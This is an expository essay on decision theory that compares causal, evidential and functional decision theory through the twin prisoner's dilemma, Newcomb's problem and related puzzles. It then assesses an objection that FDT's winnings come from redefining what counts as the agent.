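# Arbitrary conceptions of agency and the claim that a decision theory wins

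## Decision theories, the twin prisoner's dilemma and what counts as the agent

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she does not know, or cannot control, everything that affects the outcome. In the leading theories, the agent weights the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the act with the highest total, called its expected utility. The theories disagree about which probabilities to use. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act whose effects are best in expectation. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she chooses the act that would lead her to expect the best outcome if she learned that she had taken it. Philosophers have debated the two theories since the 1970s, mostly through thought experiments in which they lead to different choices.

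*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed a third option. Under functional decision theory (FDT), the agent chooses the output of her decision procedure that is best given everything that depends on that procedure. Its defenders point to how much its followers earn in the thought experiments. Critics reply that some of those earnings come from redefining the agent, and that one could equally count all bearers of the same genome as a single agent.

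### The psychological twin prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both cooperated. Yudkowsky and Soares open their paper with a version in which the other player is the agent's psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate, and neither choice has any causal influence on the other. Both know that they reason in the same way, from the same considerations. They play once, for these payoffs:

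| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

The dollars stand for utility, so a second million is worth as much as the first. The twins share a way of deciding, and whether they also share genes doesn't affect the set-up.

Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, write the three theories as one sum with a single term changed. Let *a* be an act, *s* a state of the world (here, what the twin does), *o*[*a*, *s*] the outcome of that act in that state, and *u* its utility:

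$$
\begin{aligned}
U_{\text{EDT}}(a) &= \sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\; u(o[a,s]) \\
U_{\text{CDT}}(a) &= \sum_{s} P(s \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{Act}=a))\; u(o[a,s]) \\
U_{\text{FDT}}(a) &= \sum_{s} P(s \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{fdt}(P,G)=a))\; u(o[a,s])
\end{aligned}
$$

The vertical bar in the first line means "given that". An EDT agent supposes she has learned that she does *a* and asks how likely each state would then be.

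The *do* in the second line comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. To use it, the agent needs her probabilities *P* and a graph *G* with arrows from causes to effects. She sets the variable Act to *a*, cuts the arrows leading into it, and recomputes the probabilities of the variables downstream of Act, leaving all others unchanged.

In the third line, fdt(*P*, *G*) is a variable for the output of the agent's decision procedure when it runs on her probabilities and her graph. Extra arrows in her graph lead from that output to whatever depends on it, including events in other people's minds. She then performs the same surgery as a CDT agent, but on the node for that output instead of the node for her action. Levinstein and Soares summarize this as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

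The CDT agent assigns some probability *q* to her twin cooperating. Her choice has no causal effect on the twin's, so she uses the same *q* to evaluate both acts. Cooperating has an expected value of $1,000,000*q*. Defecting has an expected value of $1,001,000*q* + $1,000(1 − *q*), which equals $1,000,000*q* + $1,000. Defecting is better by $1,000 for every value of *q*, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000.

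The EDT agent's probability that her twin will cooperate depends on her own choice. Given that she cooperates, her twin does too, and she expects $1,000,000. Given that she defects, she expects $1,000. So she cooperates. The twins don't have to be very alike for this to hold. If they make the same choice with probability *r*, cooperating has an expected payoff of 1,000,000*r* dollars and defecting has one of 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*r*, so cooperating is better when *r* is above 0.5005. However, an EDT agent who was already certain of defecting could not evaluate cooperation, because nobody can condition on an event of probability zero. Yudkowsky and Soares raise this difficulty about a related problem.

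The FDT agent cooperates because she intervenes on the procedure. If she sets its output to *cooperate*, she and her twin both cooperate, and she gets $1,000,000. If she sets it to *defect*, they both defect, and she gets $1,000.

EDT and FDT agree exactly here, but they disagree in a case that Levinstein and Soares call XOR Blackmail. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor has resolved to send her a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or she has termites and will not pay. The letter arrives. Given that she pays, she has no termites, so an EDT agent pays. But neither the payment nor the procedure that produces it affects whether the house has termites, so CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay.

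The dilemma's better-known relative is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and David Lewis later showed to have the same structure. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor who is right 99% of the time predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. The predictor has already filled the boxes. A CDT agent reasons that her choice cannot change what is in them, so she takes both and gains an extra $1,000 whatever the opaque box holds. An EDT agent expects $990,000 given that she takes only the opaque box and $11,000 given that she takes both, so she takes only the opaque box. An FDT agent calculates the same two figures and makes the same choice, but her reason is that the prediction depends on her decision procedure, so when she imagines a different output she also imagines a different prediction.

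### Subjunctive dependence

The FDT agent's graph has arrows from one decision procedure to both twins' acts, even though no signal passes between their rooms. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation these arrows represent *subjunctive dependence*. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function.

Their illustration is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each computing 6288 + 1048. The calculators may differ in design, and neither affects the other. Still, anyone who sees 7336 on one display can infer what the other shows, and it makes little sense to imagine the first calculator correctly giving a different answer while the second still gives 7336.

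Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. When a scribe in Paris copies down what her calculator displays, what she writes depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. Correlation alone is not subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would leave the Tokyo one pink.

Levinstein and Soares apply the distinction to people. Suppose 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor bases his prediction on eye colour alone. A blue-eyed FDT agent takes both boxes because the prediction does not depend on how she decides, even though the predictor may have an excellent record with blue-eyed people.

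A function that outputs *cooperate* on a given input does so of logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 is necessarily 7336. When the FDT agent compares "my procedure outputs *cooperate*" with "my procedure outputs *defect*", at least one of the two is therefore logically impossible, and nobody has a settled theory of how to reason about what would follow from an impossibility. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. Their formula avoids the problem by taking the graph of dependencies as given, much as CDT takes the causal graph as given. But Pearl has an account of how to learn a causal graph from observation and experiment, and they have no equivalent for their graph. Levinstein and Soares add that FDT needs a theory of how similar two algorithms must be for their outputs to vary together. These gaps matter little with an exact psychological twin, because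 on any account an FDT defender would accept, two runs of the same function on the same input give the same output.

### Updatelessness

FDT also differs from CDT in how an agent uses her observations. The standard example is Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, the customary name for an honest and near-perfect predictor, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails.

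Once you know that the coin landed tails, paying only loses you $100. Before the toss, a plan to pay was worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950. CDT and EDT agents both *update* on the result of the toss, choose the best act given that result, and refuse to pay. An *updateless* agent pays, because she still follows the policy that looked best before her observations.

The idea goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the first statement of what became updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai pictures the chooser as a program that receives all its memories and sense data as input and must return an output. The program considers what would follow, everywhere it runs, from each output it could return on that input. It never explicitly revises its probabilities.

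Dai later found a bug in this. The entry *Updateless Decision Theory* on the forum LessWrong illustrates it with an agent who sees the result of a coin toss and then picks $10 or $20, but gets nothing if she would have picked differently on the other result. If she chooses each act separately, she can settle on $10 because she expects that she would also have picked $10 on the other result. If she instead chooses a *policy*, a rule that assigns an act to every possible observation, she always takes $20. The corrected version of UDT therefore selects policies.

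FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares formalise it, gets a similar effect by intervening on a different variable. A CDT agent conditions on a new observation, whereas an FDT agent intervenes on the output of her procedure *on that observation* and leaves open that a different output might have meant a different observation. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they would rather run the calculation over policies, but that the choice makes no difference to the problems in their paper.

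*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (July 2026) proposes treating updatelessness as loyalty to commitments one's past self would have made, rather than as part of a theory of rational choice. It leaves the question that divides CDT from EDT to decision theory proper.

### Garrabrant's grid

The twin dilemma and the counterfactual mugging seem to depend on different issues, and researchers at MIRI separated them early. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) lists "policy selection" and "logical counterfactuals" as two distinct insights. The most complete classification comes from a chat that Rob Bensinger posted in 2021 as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*. In it, Joe Carlsmith and Nick Beckstead of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy questioned Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, and Garrabrant answered with a 2×2×2 grid.

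Decision theories differ partly in what the agent takes herself to be. Garrabrant contrasts the view "I am an algorithm" with the view "I am a physical object", and thinks most decision theorists have not really considered the first. A *conception of agency* is a rule for what counts as one and the same agent; people in this debate often call it an "agent ontology". On the *physical conception*, the agent is one particular body or machine. On the *algorithmic conception*, she is a decision procedure, present wherever that procedure runs. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this contrast when they borrow the philosopher C. S. Peirce's distinction between a type and its tokens. They say that the CDT agent intervenes on the token "my action is *a*", while the FDT agent intervenes on the type.

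Another axis is how the agent imagines her options, with EDT's conditionals ("given that I do this") or with counterfactuals of the kind CDT uses ("if I were to do this"). The last is whether she is updateful or updateless. Here are all eight combinations, with the theory that fits each most closely and what its followers do when they meet their psychological twins:

| The agent is | Options imagined through | Observations | Closest theory | Twin dilemma |
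|---|---|---|---|---|
| a body | counterfactuals | updateful | CDT | defect |
| a body | counterfactuals | updateless | updateless CDT | defect |
| a body | conditionals | updateful | EDT | cooperate |
| a body | conditionals | updateless | updateless EDT | cooperate |
| an algorithm | counterfactuals | updateful | timeless decision theory | cooperate |
| an algorithm | counterfactuals | updateless | FDT, as in the 2017 paper | cooperate |
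| an algorithm | conditionals | updateful | no common name | cooperate |
| an algorithm | conditionals | updateless | UDT, as Dai prefers it | cooperate |

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is FDT's immediate predecessor. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) extends CDT's causal graphs to represent the agent's decision as the output of an abstract computation. In his earlier post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he advises agents to choose as though they controlled the output of the computation they implement, wherever it runs. That makes TDT algorithmic and counterfactual. It is also updateful, and a TDT agent refuses to pay in the counterfactual mugging.

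FDT is harder to classify. Demski says in the exchange that FDT may or may not be updateless, and that "Updateful FDT is basically TDT." Bensinger instead recalls that FDT was meant to be algorithmic and updateless, with no stand on conditionals versus counterfactuals, and that the paper used counterfactuals because they were easier to explain to philosophers. A footnote in the paper allows for an evidential FDT. Garrabrant considers the algorithm axis the heart of FDT, whatever the paper chose on the other two axes, and he suspects that the choice between conditionals and counterfactuals may stop making sense once one correctly identifies with one's algorithm. The table follows the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares printed.

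Demski would also divide the first axis into three positions. An agent may think "I am my one instance" and evaluate the acts of a single body, "I am my instances" and evaluate an act as performed by all of them, or "I am my policy" and evaluate whole mappings from observations to acts. The middle position is enough for the twin dilemma, but it can leave someone stuck on a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. In this variant, the predictor puts in the million only if he foresees that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing two full boxes. He is predicting her policy, and someone used to thinking about single acts can easily conclude that the problem makes no sense. Demski resists going further and evaluating whole algorithms, because an agent can't replace the algorithm she is running and controls only what it outputs.

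### Which axis does the work

CDT and FDT are two steps apart on the grid because they differ over what the agent is and over updating. Only one of these differences matters in the twin dilemma, which is easy to check by considering each separately.

Making a CDT agent updateless doesn't change her choice in the twin prisoner's dilemma if she still thinks of herself as one body. She observes nothing beyond the rules of the game, so her prior and current beliefs coincide and a policy is just an act. Nothing her body does affects her twin's choice, so defecting is still better by $1,000. If she instead remains updateful but takes herself to be a procedure that runs in both rooms, she intervenes on the procedure's output. Her twin's act then changes with hers, and cooperating is better by $999,000. This agent follows TDT. Making her updateless as well turns her into an FDT agent but doesn't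 change the payoffs.

This relies on the dilemma as Yudkowsky and Soares state it, where the twins already exist and no copying takes place, so it makes no difference whether the agent updates. Suppose instead that a machine had copied one twin from the other last week, and that "before one's observations" meant before the copying. Then even an agent who identified with a single body could count the copy's later choice among the effects of her policy, and she would cooperate. LessWrong's entry makes the same point about the counterfactual mugging, where a CDT agent will agree to pay if she can commit herself before Omega scans her, but not afterwards.

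The remaining axis can produce cooperation too. An EDT agent who thinks of herself as one body cooperates with her twin because her own cooperation is good evidence of the twin's. Demski remarks that a causal decision theorist can read EDT as the mistaken belief that one controls everything correlated with oneself, including other instances, and that this particular mistake is nearly right on the algorithmic conception. So mutual cooperation doesn't prove that the players think of themselves as algorithms. But FDT as published keeps CDT's counterfactuals, and the two theories differ in the twin dilemma only over whether the person in the other room counts, for the purpose of choosing, as the agent herself.

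## The case for judging decision theories by their results

In the psychological twin prisoner's dilemma, FDT agents earn a thousand times as much as CDT agents. FDT's defenders treat this difference as evidence for their theory. Their argument extends one that evidential decision theorists have made against CDT since the 1970s, which David Lewis named "Why ain'cha rich?" in 1981.

### The argument for one-boxing

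In Newcomb's problem, *one-boxing* means taking only the opaque box and *two-boxing* means taking both. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, give a version of the argument that Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, lays out in four steps. Slightly reworded, they are:

1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxers make more on average than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
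3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So CDT commits anyone who faces Newcomb's problem to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to one-box. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. A CDT agent can work out these figures before she enters the room, and she doesn't dispute them. The argument includes the word "foreseeably" because a lucky gain doesn't show that a choice was wise. A lottery winner is richer than people who never bought a ticket, even though the average buyer loses money. One-boxers do better on average, so their advantage doesn't depend on that kind of luck.

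Schwarz says in *Why ain'cha rich?* that this is the only argument for one-boxing that Ahmed discusses at any length in his book on the subject. Causalists have several replies. One is the "opportunity defence" that two-boxers never had a chance at the million, which *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* argues against. Another is Gallow's view, in *Riches and Rationality*, that rational people are the ones who create wealth, whether or not they end up with the most.

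Weatherson has a different complaint. He thinks evidential decision theorists can't use the argument consistently, because EDT agents foreseeably do worse in other games. In his example, a chooser sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon who has accurately predicted her strategy, but hasn't seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. Her payoffs are:

| Coin | She says | Demon guesses right | Demon guesses wrong |
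|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 28 | 40 |
| Tails | Down | 44 | 0 |

Everyone says Up on heads. On tails, an EDT agent says Down, because she expects the demon to have foreseen this and to guess correctly, which gets her 44. But her announcements then reveal how the coin landed, so the demon also guesses correctly on heads, and she averages 42. Someone who says Up on both results, as followers of Gallow's version of CDT do, leaves the demon guessing at random and averages 127.

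Ahmed and Price had already answered a similar example from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, partly by objecting that he averaged over the wrong population of acts. So even evidentialists agree that "on average" needs some explanation before anyone can use it to rank theories.

Weatherson says his objection doesn't apply to theories like FDT. It works against theories whose followers judge a choice only by what can still happen after it. A chooser who compared whole policies in his game would compare 127 with 42 and always say Up. The argument from results therefore suits FDT better than EDT.

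### What FDT agents earn

Yudkowsky and Soares measure theories by "utility achieved", the average utility they would expect an agent to get if she faced the same dilemma repeatedly. They assume that her beliefs about the dilemma are accurate. When they write that FDT outperforms CDT, they mean that FDT agents get more utility on average.

The average covers every run of the problem, including those in which the agent never faces her current situation. This matters in their *mechanical blackmail* problem. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the victim, unless the victim pays $1,000. She starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. CDT and EDT agents pay if they find the program running, so she blackmails them. An FDT agent would refuse to pay, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never starts the program.

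Now suppose that the blackmailer wrongly targets a refuser 0.09% of the time. An FDT agent who gets the letter still refuses, and she loses $1,000,000 where a CDT agent would have lost $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares count her as the better performer because refusers lose $900 on average and payers lose $1,000. (At any error rate above 0.1%, she would pay.)

They compare the theories on several other problems:

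- **Smoking lesion.** A lesion makes people love smoking and usually gives them fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. An EDT agent refrains because smoking would be bad news about her health. CDT and FDT agents smoke.
- **Parfit's hitchhiker.** A driver will rescue someone dying in the desert only if she will pay $1,000 once they reach the city. The driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. CDT and EDT agents know that they would see no point in paying after they arrived, so they can't honestly promise to.
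- **Death in Damascus.** Death is a perfect predictor and will be waiting wherever the agent goes tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or spend $1,000 fleeing to Aleppo, and dies either way. An FDT agent stays. A CDT agent always thinks that the city she doesn't expect to be in looks safer. On the solution proposed by James Joyce, a leading causal decision theorist, she flees just under half the time.

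*Cheating Death in Damascus* adds two variants, with life now worth $1,000. In one, fleeing is free and the agent can pay $1 to let a truly random coin choose her city, giving her an even chance of escaping Death. A CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so she thinks she already has at least an even chance and doesn't buy the coin. In the other, *Death on Olympus*, she can also climb a mountain where dying comes with a conversation with the gods, worth $500 after the cost of the climb. For any fixed location of Death, one city or the other would be worth more than the mountain, so a CDT agent goes to a city, dies there and gets nothing.

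These are the average payoffs that follow from the set-ups, assuming that the driver's 99% accuracy applies to honest and dishonest promises alike:

| Problem | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological twin prisoner's dilemma | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Newcomb's problem | $990,000 | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes | $11,000 | $11,000 | $990,010 |
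| Parfit's hitchhiker | −$990,000 | −$990,000 | −$10,990 |
| Smoking lesion (gain from smoking) | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| XOR Blackmail (when there are no termites) | −$1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Mechanical blackmail (perfect predictor) | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $0 |
| Death in Damascus (travel costs) | $0 | about −$500 | $0 |
| Random coin | $499 | $0 | $499 |
| Death on Olympus | $500 | $0 | $500 |

FDT agents never earn less than their rivals on these problems, but FDT's defenders chose the problems. Yudkowsky and Soares would drop the smoking lesion because, if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and the correlation that worries the EDT agent would disappear. The problem therefore works only if the EDT agent has false beliefs about people like herself. XOR Blackmail makes the same point against EDT without this defect.

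Causalists have traditionally defended two-boxing by appealing to dominance rather than payoffs, since two-boxing gets you $1,000 more whatever is in the opaque box. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this argument holds the prediction fixed while the choice varies, which is how a CDT agent imagines her options. If you instead hold fixed the match between prediction and choice, one-boxing dominates. Each theory has its own notion of dominance, so they conclude that "dominance doesn't afford us a neutral criterion", and they turn to payoffs because people on all sides want more utility. They also argue that any parent would be glad to hear that their daughter followed FDT, since she would get more of what she wants out of life. It would be strange if the correct theory were one you didn't want your children to learn.

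Levinstein and Soares put less weight on winnings. They choose cases where they think the right answer is clear, and concede that Newcomb's problem can't settle the matter because intuitions about it differ so much. One of their cases shows that FDT's defenders don't simply compare the average payoffs of people who choose differently.

In *Murder Lesion*, you are deciding whether to shoot a despot. A hit is worth 10 and a miss is worth −30. One person in five has a lesion that makes people more willing to shoot but also makes them miss. Levinstein and Soares suppose that some people shoot or hold back automatically, whatever FDT recommends, and that the rest follow its advice. For those who follow it, shooting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so FDT recommends shooting. They admit that shooters may still do worse on average than people who hold back, but attribute this to factors outside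 FDT's control.

This is sensible, but it departs from the first step of the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, which compares the average payoffs of one-boxers and two-boxers. By that standard, Murder Lesion could count against FDT. FDT's defenders need to judge a theory more narrowly, by how much difference following its advice makes.

### Fair problems

No decision theory's followers can do best in every problem that a philosopher might invent. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers always pick the option that comes first in the alphabet. They do badly in most dilemmas, but they get rich if a reliable predictor rewards people for following this rule and punishes everyone else. Even then, nobody would conclude that choosing alphabetically is rational.

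Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to *fair problems*, since a single problem designed to punish FDT agents would otherwise refute it. In a fair problem, the agent has accurate beliefs, and her payoff depends only on what she does or would do in that problem, not on which theory led her to act that way. They report that they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT agents lose to agents who follow a rival theory.

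In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) imagines a law under which the government tortures everyone who thinks FDT is the right view. FDT's followers would not be better off under this law.

This law punishes people for accepting a theory, not for anything they choose. It spares someone who rejects FDT but makes every choice an FDT agent would make, and it punishes someone who accepts FDT but takes both boxes in a moment of greed. So the suffering of FDT's followers is no evidence that they choose badly, just as a law against believing in evolution would be no evidence against evolution.

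The objection somewhat weakens the argument about the daughter. Under the torture law, a loving parent would keep books on FDT away from her. If the argument is simply that the correct theory is the most beneficial one to hold, then a government can change which theory is correct by passing a law. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need to restrict this argument to fair problems, just as they need to elsewhere.

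*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, gives another reason to ignore problems like this. For every problem in which someone pays $1,000,000 only to CDT's followers, there is a mirror image in which someone pays it only to FDT's followers. If the two get equal weight, they cancel out, and only fair problems affect the total score. But this argument assumes equal weights, which someone living under the torture law would have no reason to accept. The distinction between punishing a theory and punishing a choice doesn't need that assumption.

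Bentham's Bulldog expects his opponents to call his examples unfair, and answers that Newcomb's problem is unfair in exactly the same way, because the money depends on your judgment in a decision problem. This reply is less convincing. Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone who predictably one-boxes, whatever their reasons, while no choice of boxes would satisfy the torturers in his examples. EDT and FDT agents both get the million, for different reasons, and so does someone who picks whichever option comes first alphabetically, since "one" comes before "two".

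Another of his examples, in which a predictor gives $1,000,000 to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem and nothing to anyone who would one-box, is harder to classify. The predictor rewards a choice, but one in a different problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares had already excluded an almost identical case for that reason. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* adds that an FDT agent would two-box and collect the money if she and any simulation of her knew they were facing this predictor. She loses only if the predictor's simulation of her wrongly believes it is facing the ordinary Newcomb's problem.

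However, nobody has a precise definition of fairness. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who does the same thing as the copy. The punishment depends only on what people do, yet the FDT agent always loses and a CDT agent might win. They think one should instead compare the FDT agent with a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of *himself*. But they have no general method for turning a problem that is unfair to one theory into the equivalent problem for another.

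### Greene's experiments

In *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), the philosopher Preston Greene argues that decision theorists should invent theories as engineers do and test them as scientists do. A drug trial measures how a dependent variable, the patients' health, responds to an independent variable, the treatment. In decision theory, the dependent variable is how much the agent gets of what she values. Decision theorists usually deduce the results from the description of the problem, though they could also run simulated tournaments.

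Greene finds a precedent in the economist Thomas Schelling. In one game, two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and they win a prize if their answers match. The standard game-theoretic answer is to pick at random, which wins half the time. People do much better because most of them say heads. Schelling held that the best rule anyone can find for such a game is a rational rule, whether or not it follows from axioms.

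To run one of Greene's experiments, you describe what the agent believes, imagine a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, and work out the average payoffs. You also assume that she can calculate without limit. The payoffs must make no essential reference to the theory she uses, a condition that Greene calls *theory-extensionality*. This excludes the torture law and Greene's own example, a demon who kills followers of CDT. Counting their deaths against CDT would be like declaring a flu drug worse than a placebo after someone had poisoned every patient who took the drug.

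For Greene, the dispute over Newcomb's problem is mainly about what to vary in the experiment:

| What varies | What stays fixed | Opaque box | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Everything the act doesn't cause, including the prediction | Two-box | Two-box |
| The act | Only what the act gives no evidence about | One-box | Two-box |
| The decision theory | Everything that adopting the theory doesn't cause | One-box | One-box |

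Two-boxing always adds $1,000 if you vary the act and hold the prediction fixed. But if you give people different theories before the predictor studies them, the ones whose theory recommends one-boxing mostly get $1,000,000. Greene prefers the second experiment for judging rationality. Weak abilities, false beliefs and bad luck can all keep people from their goals, but he finds it odd to think that being rational could too.

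Greene's programme can suit causalists because the bottom row of the table requires only causal dependence. The theory an agent adopts before the prediction causally affects what the predictor predicts, so a causalist can define expected utility in causal terms and still endorse one-boxing. Greene advises causalists who would rather vary the act to accept that rational people sometimes end up poorer, and to stop saying that the predictor rewards irrationality, because she rewards one-boxing.

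The method also helps answer an objection from Bentham's Bulldog, who argues that EDT agents do best in the smoking lesion problem because fewer of them smoke and they will therefore be healthier on average. But neither smoking nor adopting a theory that recommends it affects who has the lesion. Unless the lesion also makes people less likely to adopt EDT, EDT agents get cancer as often as everyone else and miss out on the pleasure of smoking.

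Unlike FDT's proponents, Greene defends a standard for judging theories rather than a particular theory. He applies it to three earlier proposals and finds none entirely satisfactory. For example, Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" sticks to plans she has made, but she two-boxes if nobody warned her about the prediction, because she had no plan to stick to. Christopher Meacham's agent follows the strategy she would have chosen from her earliest beliefs, before she had any evidence. But on a causal reading, whether this strategy includes one-boxing depends on how likely she would have thought it that the prediction was still in the future, and it is hard to say what that probability should be. Greene suggests that FDT might solve this problem, and that its defenders should have to use his method to show that it does.

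Greene also disagrees with Levinstein and Soares about which winnings count. Suppose that the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born. Levinstein and Soares hold that subjunctive dependence doesn't require any particular order in time, so an FDT agent one-boxes as usual. Greene replies that no theory the agent adopts could have influenced such a prediction, so an experiment on this case might measure how good some process is at generating agents, but not how rationally those agents decide. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for a theory whose followers match or beat all rivals in every fair problem, but Greene suspects that no such theory exists.

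### The same problem and the same currency

All these arguments assume that agents who follow different theories face the same problem and that their payoffs are measured by the same standard. Similarly, a drug trial could not show which drug works better if the patients on each drug had different diseases, or if each manufacturer defined a cure differently.

It isn't obvious what counts as giving two agents the same problem. In the psychological twin prisoner's dilemma, the CDT agent plays against another CDT agent, and the FDT agent plays against another FDT agent. If either agent knew that its opponent always defects, it would defect and get $1,000. If it knew that its opponent always cooperates, it would defect and get $1,001,000. FDT agents earn more only if we hold fixed the description "your opponent decides as you do" rather than the opponent. The same goes for Newcomb's problem,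 where Yudkowsky and Soares give each agent a predictor who has studied that particular agent.

Yudkowsky and Soares count the dollars that reach each player. We can call this the *outside score*: the payoff an observer counts for each physical player, whatever the player's theory says an agent is. Two FDT agents in a twin dilemma may regard themselves as one procedure running in two rooms. Yudkowsky and Soares still credit each of them with $1,000,000, rather than crediting the pair with $2,000,000, so they can compare the individual payoff with the $1,000 that each CDT agent receives.

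## The genetic decision theory objection

According to the argument from results, FDT earns each player $999,000 more than CDT does in the psychological twin prisoner's dilemma. In 2022, a critic of the FDT papers answered this argument by inventing a theory that does equally well for an absurd reason. In *genetic decision theory* (GDT), everyone who shares a genome counts as a single agent. Identical twins who follow GDT cooperate with each other, so GDT "outperforms" CDT in the same sense that FDT does. The critic thinks we learn nothing about how to choose from GDT's success or from FDT's.

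### Building the theory

The construction starts with a definition of the agent. On the algorithmic conception, two bodies belong to the same agent if they run the same decision procedure. This sorts all bodies into non-overlapping groups, called equivalence classes, and each group is one agent. The *genetic conception* groups bodies by genome instead, so most people are agents with one body each, and a pair of identical twins is one agent with two bodies.

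A GDT agent imagines her options much as a CDT agent does, by intervening on a variable and working out the effects. The CDT agent's variable is what her own body does. The GDT agent's variable, which we can call *G*, is what the bearers of her genome do, and each bearer's act is downstream of it. In the notation that Levinstein and Soares use for the other theories, the expected utility of an act *a* becomes

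$$
U_{\text{GDT}}(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid \mathrm{do}(G=a))\; u(o[a,s])
$$

The critic describes this as intervening on the purely biological parts of your predisposition, "whatever that means". He isn't trying to make it plausible.

Suppose two identical twins are in the separate rooms, with the usual payoffs. If one twin sets *G* to *cooperate*, both cooperate, and she gets $1,000,000. If she sets it to *defect*, both defect, and she gets $1,000. The twins have zero probability of acting differently, so the payoffs of $1,001,000 and $0 don't affect her calculation. She compares only *u*(*C*, *C*) with *u*(*D*, *D*), and she cooperates. If her twin also follows GDT, each of them gets $1,000,000 by the outside score, whereas a pair of CDT twins would get $1,000 each.

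GDT and FDT agents part ways when the players share genes but not a decision procedure, or the reverse. Assuming that neither player's choice depends on the other's in any further way, the theories recommend:

| The players share | CDT | FDT | GDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| genes and a procedure | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| only a procedure | defect | cooperate | defect |
| only genes | defect | defect | cooperate |
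| neither | defect | defect | defect |

A GDT agent without an identical twin behaves exactly like a CDT agent. A GDT agent whose twin decides differently may cooperate and get nothing, and some people take this as proof that the genetic conception is false.

### The argument

The critic's reasoning comes to this:

1. A decision theory covers how an agent imagines her options and whether she updates on her observations. What counts as one agent is a separate, metaphysical question.
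2. FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares formalise it, is updateless CDT on the algorithmic conception.
3. Updating makes no difference in the twin prisoner's dilemma. So FDT agents earn more there than CDT agents only because they have a different conception of agency.
4. GDT agents earn more than CDT agents when the twins are identical, by the same amount, and again only because they have a different conception of agency.
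5. So if FDT's earnings in the twin dilemma are a reason to prefer it to CDT, GDT's earnings are an equally good reason to prefer GDT to CDT.
6. GDT's earnings are no reason to prefer it.
7. So FDT's earnings in the twin dilemma are no reason to prefer it to CDT.

He is objecting to an argument for FDT, and says that for all he knows the algorithmic conception may be the better way to think about agents. But he wants people to settle on a conception first, for reasons other than winnings, and then compare every theory within it. Anyone who hasn't settled on a conception should treat FDT and updateless CDT as the same theory, since they don't differ on anything that belongs to decision theory.

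Others have made similar complaints. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* quotes a remark that FDT is "not playing the same game as CDT or EDT", which makes it odd to spend a whole paper comparing them. *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (July 2026) agrees that FDT agents get more utility because nobody blackmails them, but argues that this only shows that you should turn yourself into such an agent in advance. It doesn't show that you should refuse to pay if you are already facing blackmail and have never considered the question. On this view, justifying refusal then requires an unusual belief about reality, such as that you may exist only inside the predictor's reasoning. The paper is sympathetic to such beliefs and wants FDT's defenders to state them openly.

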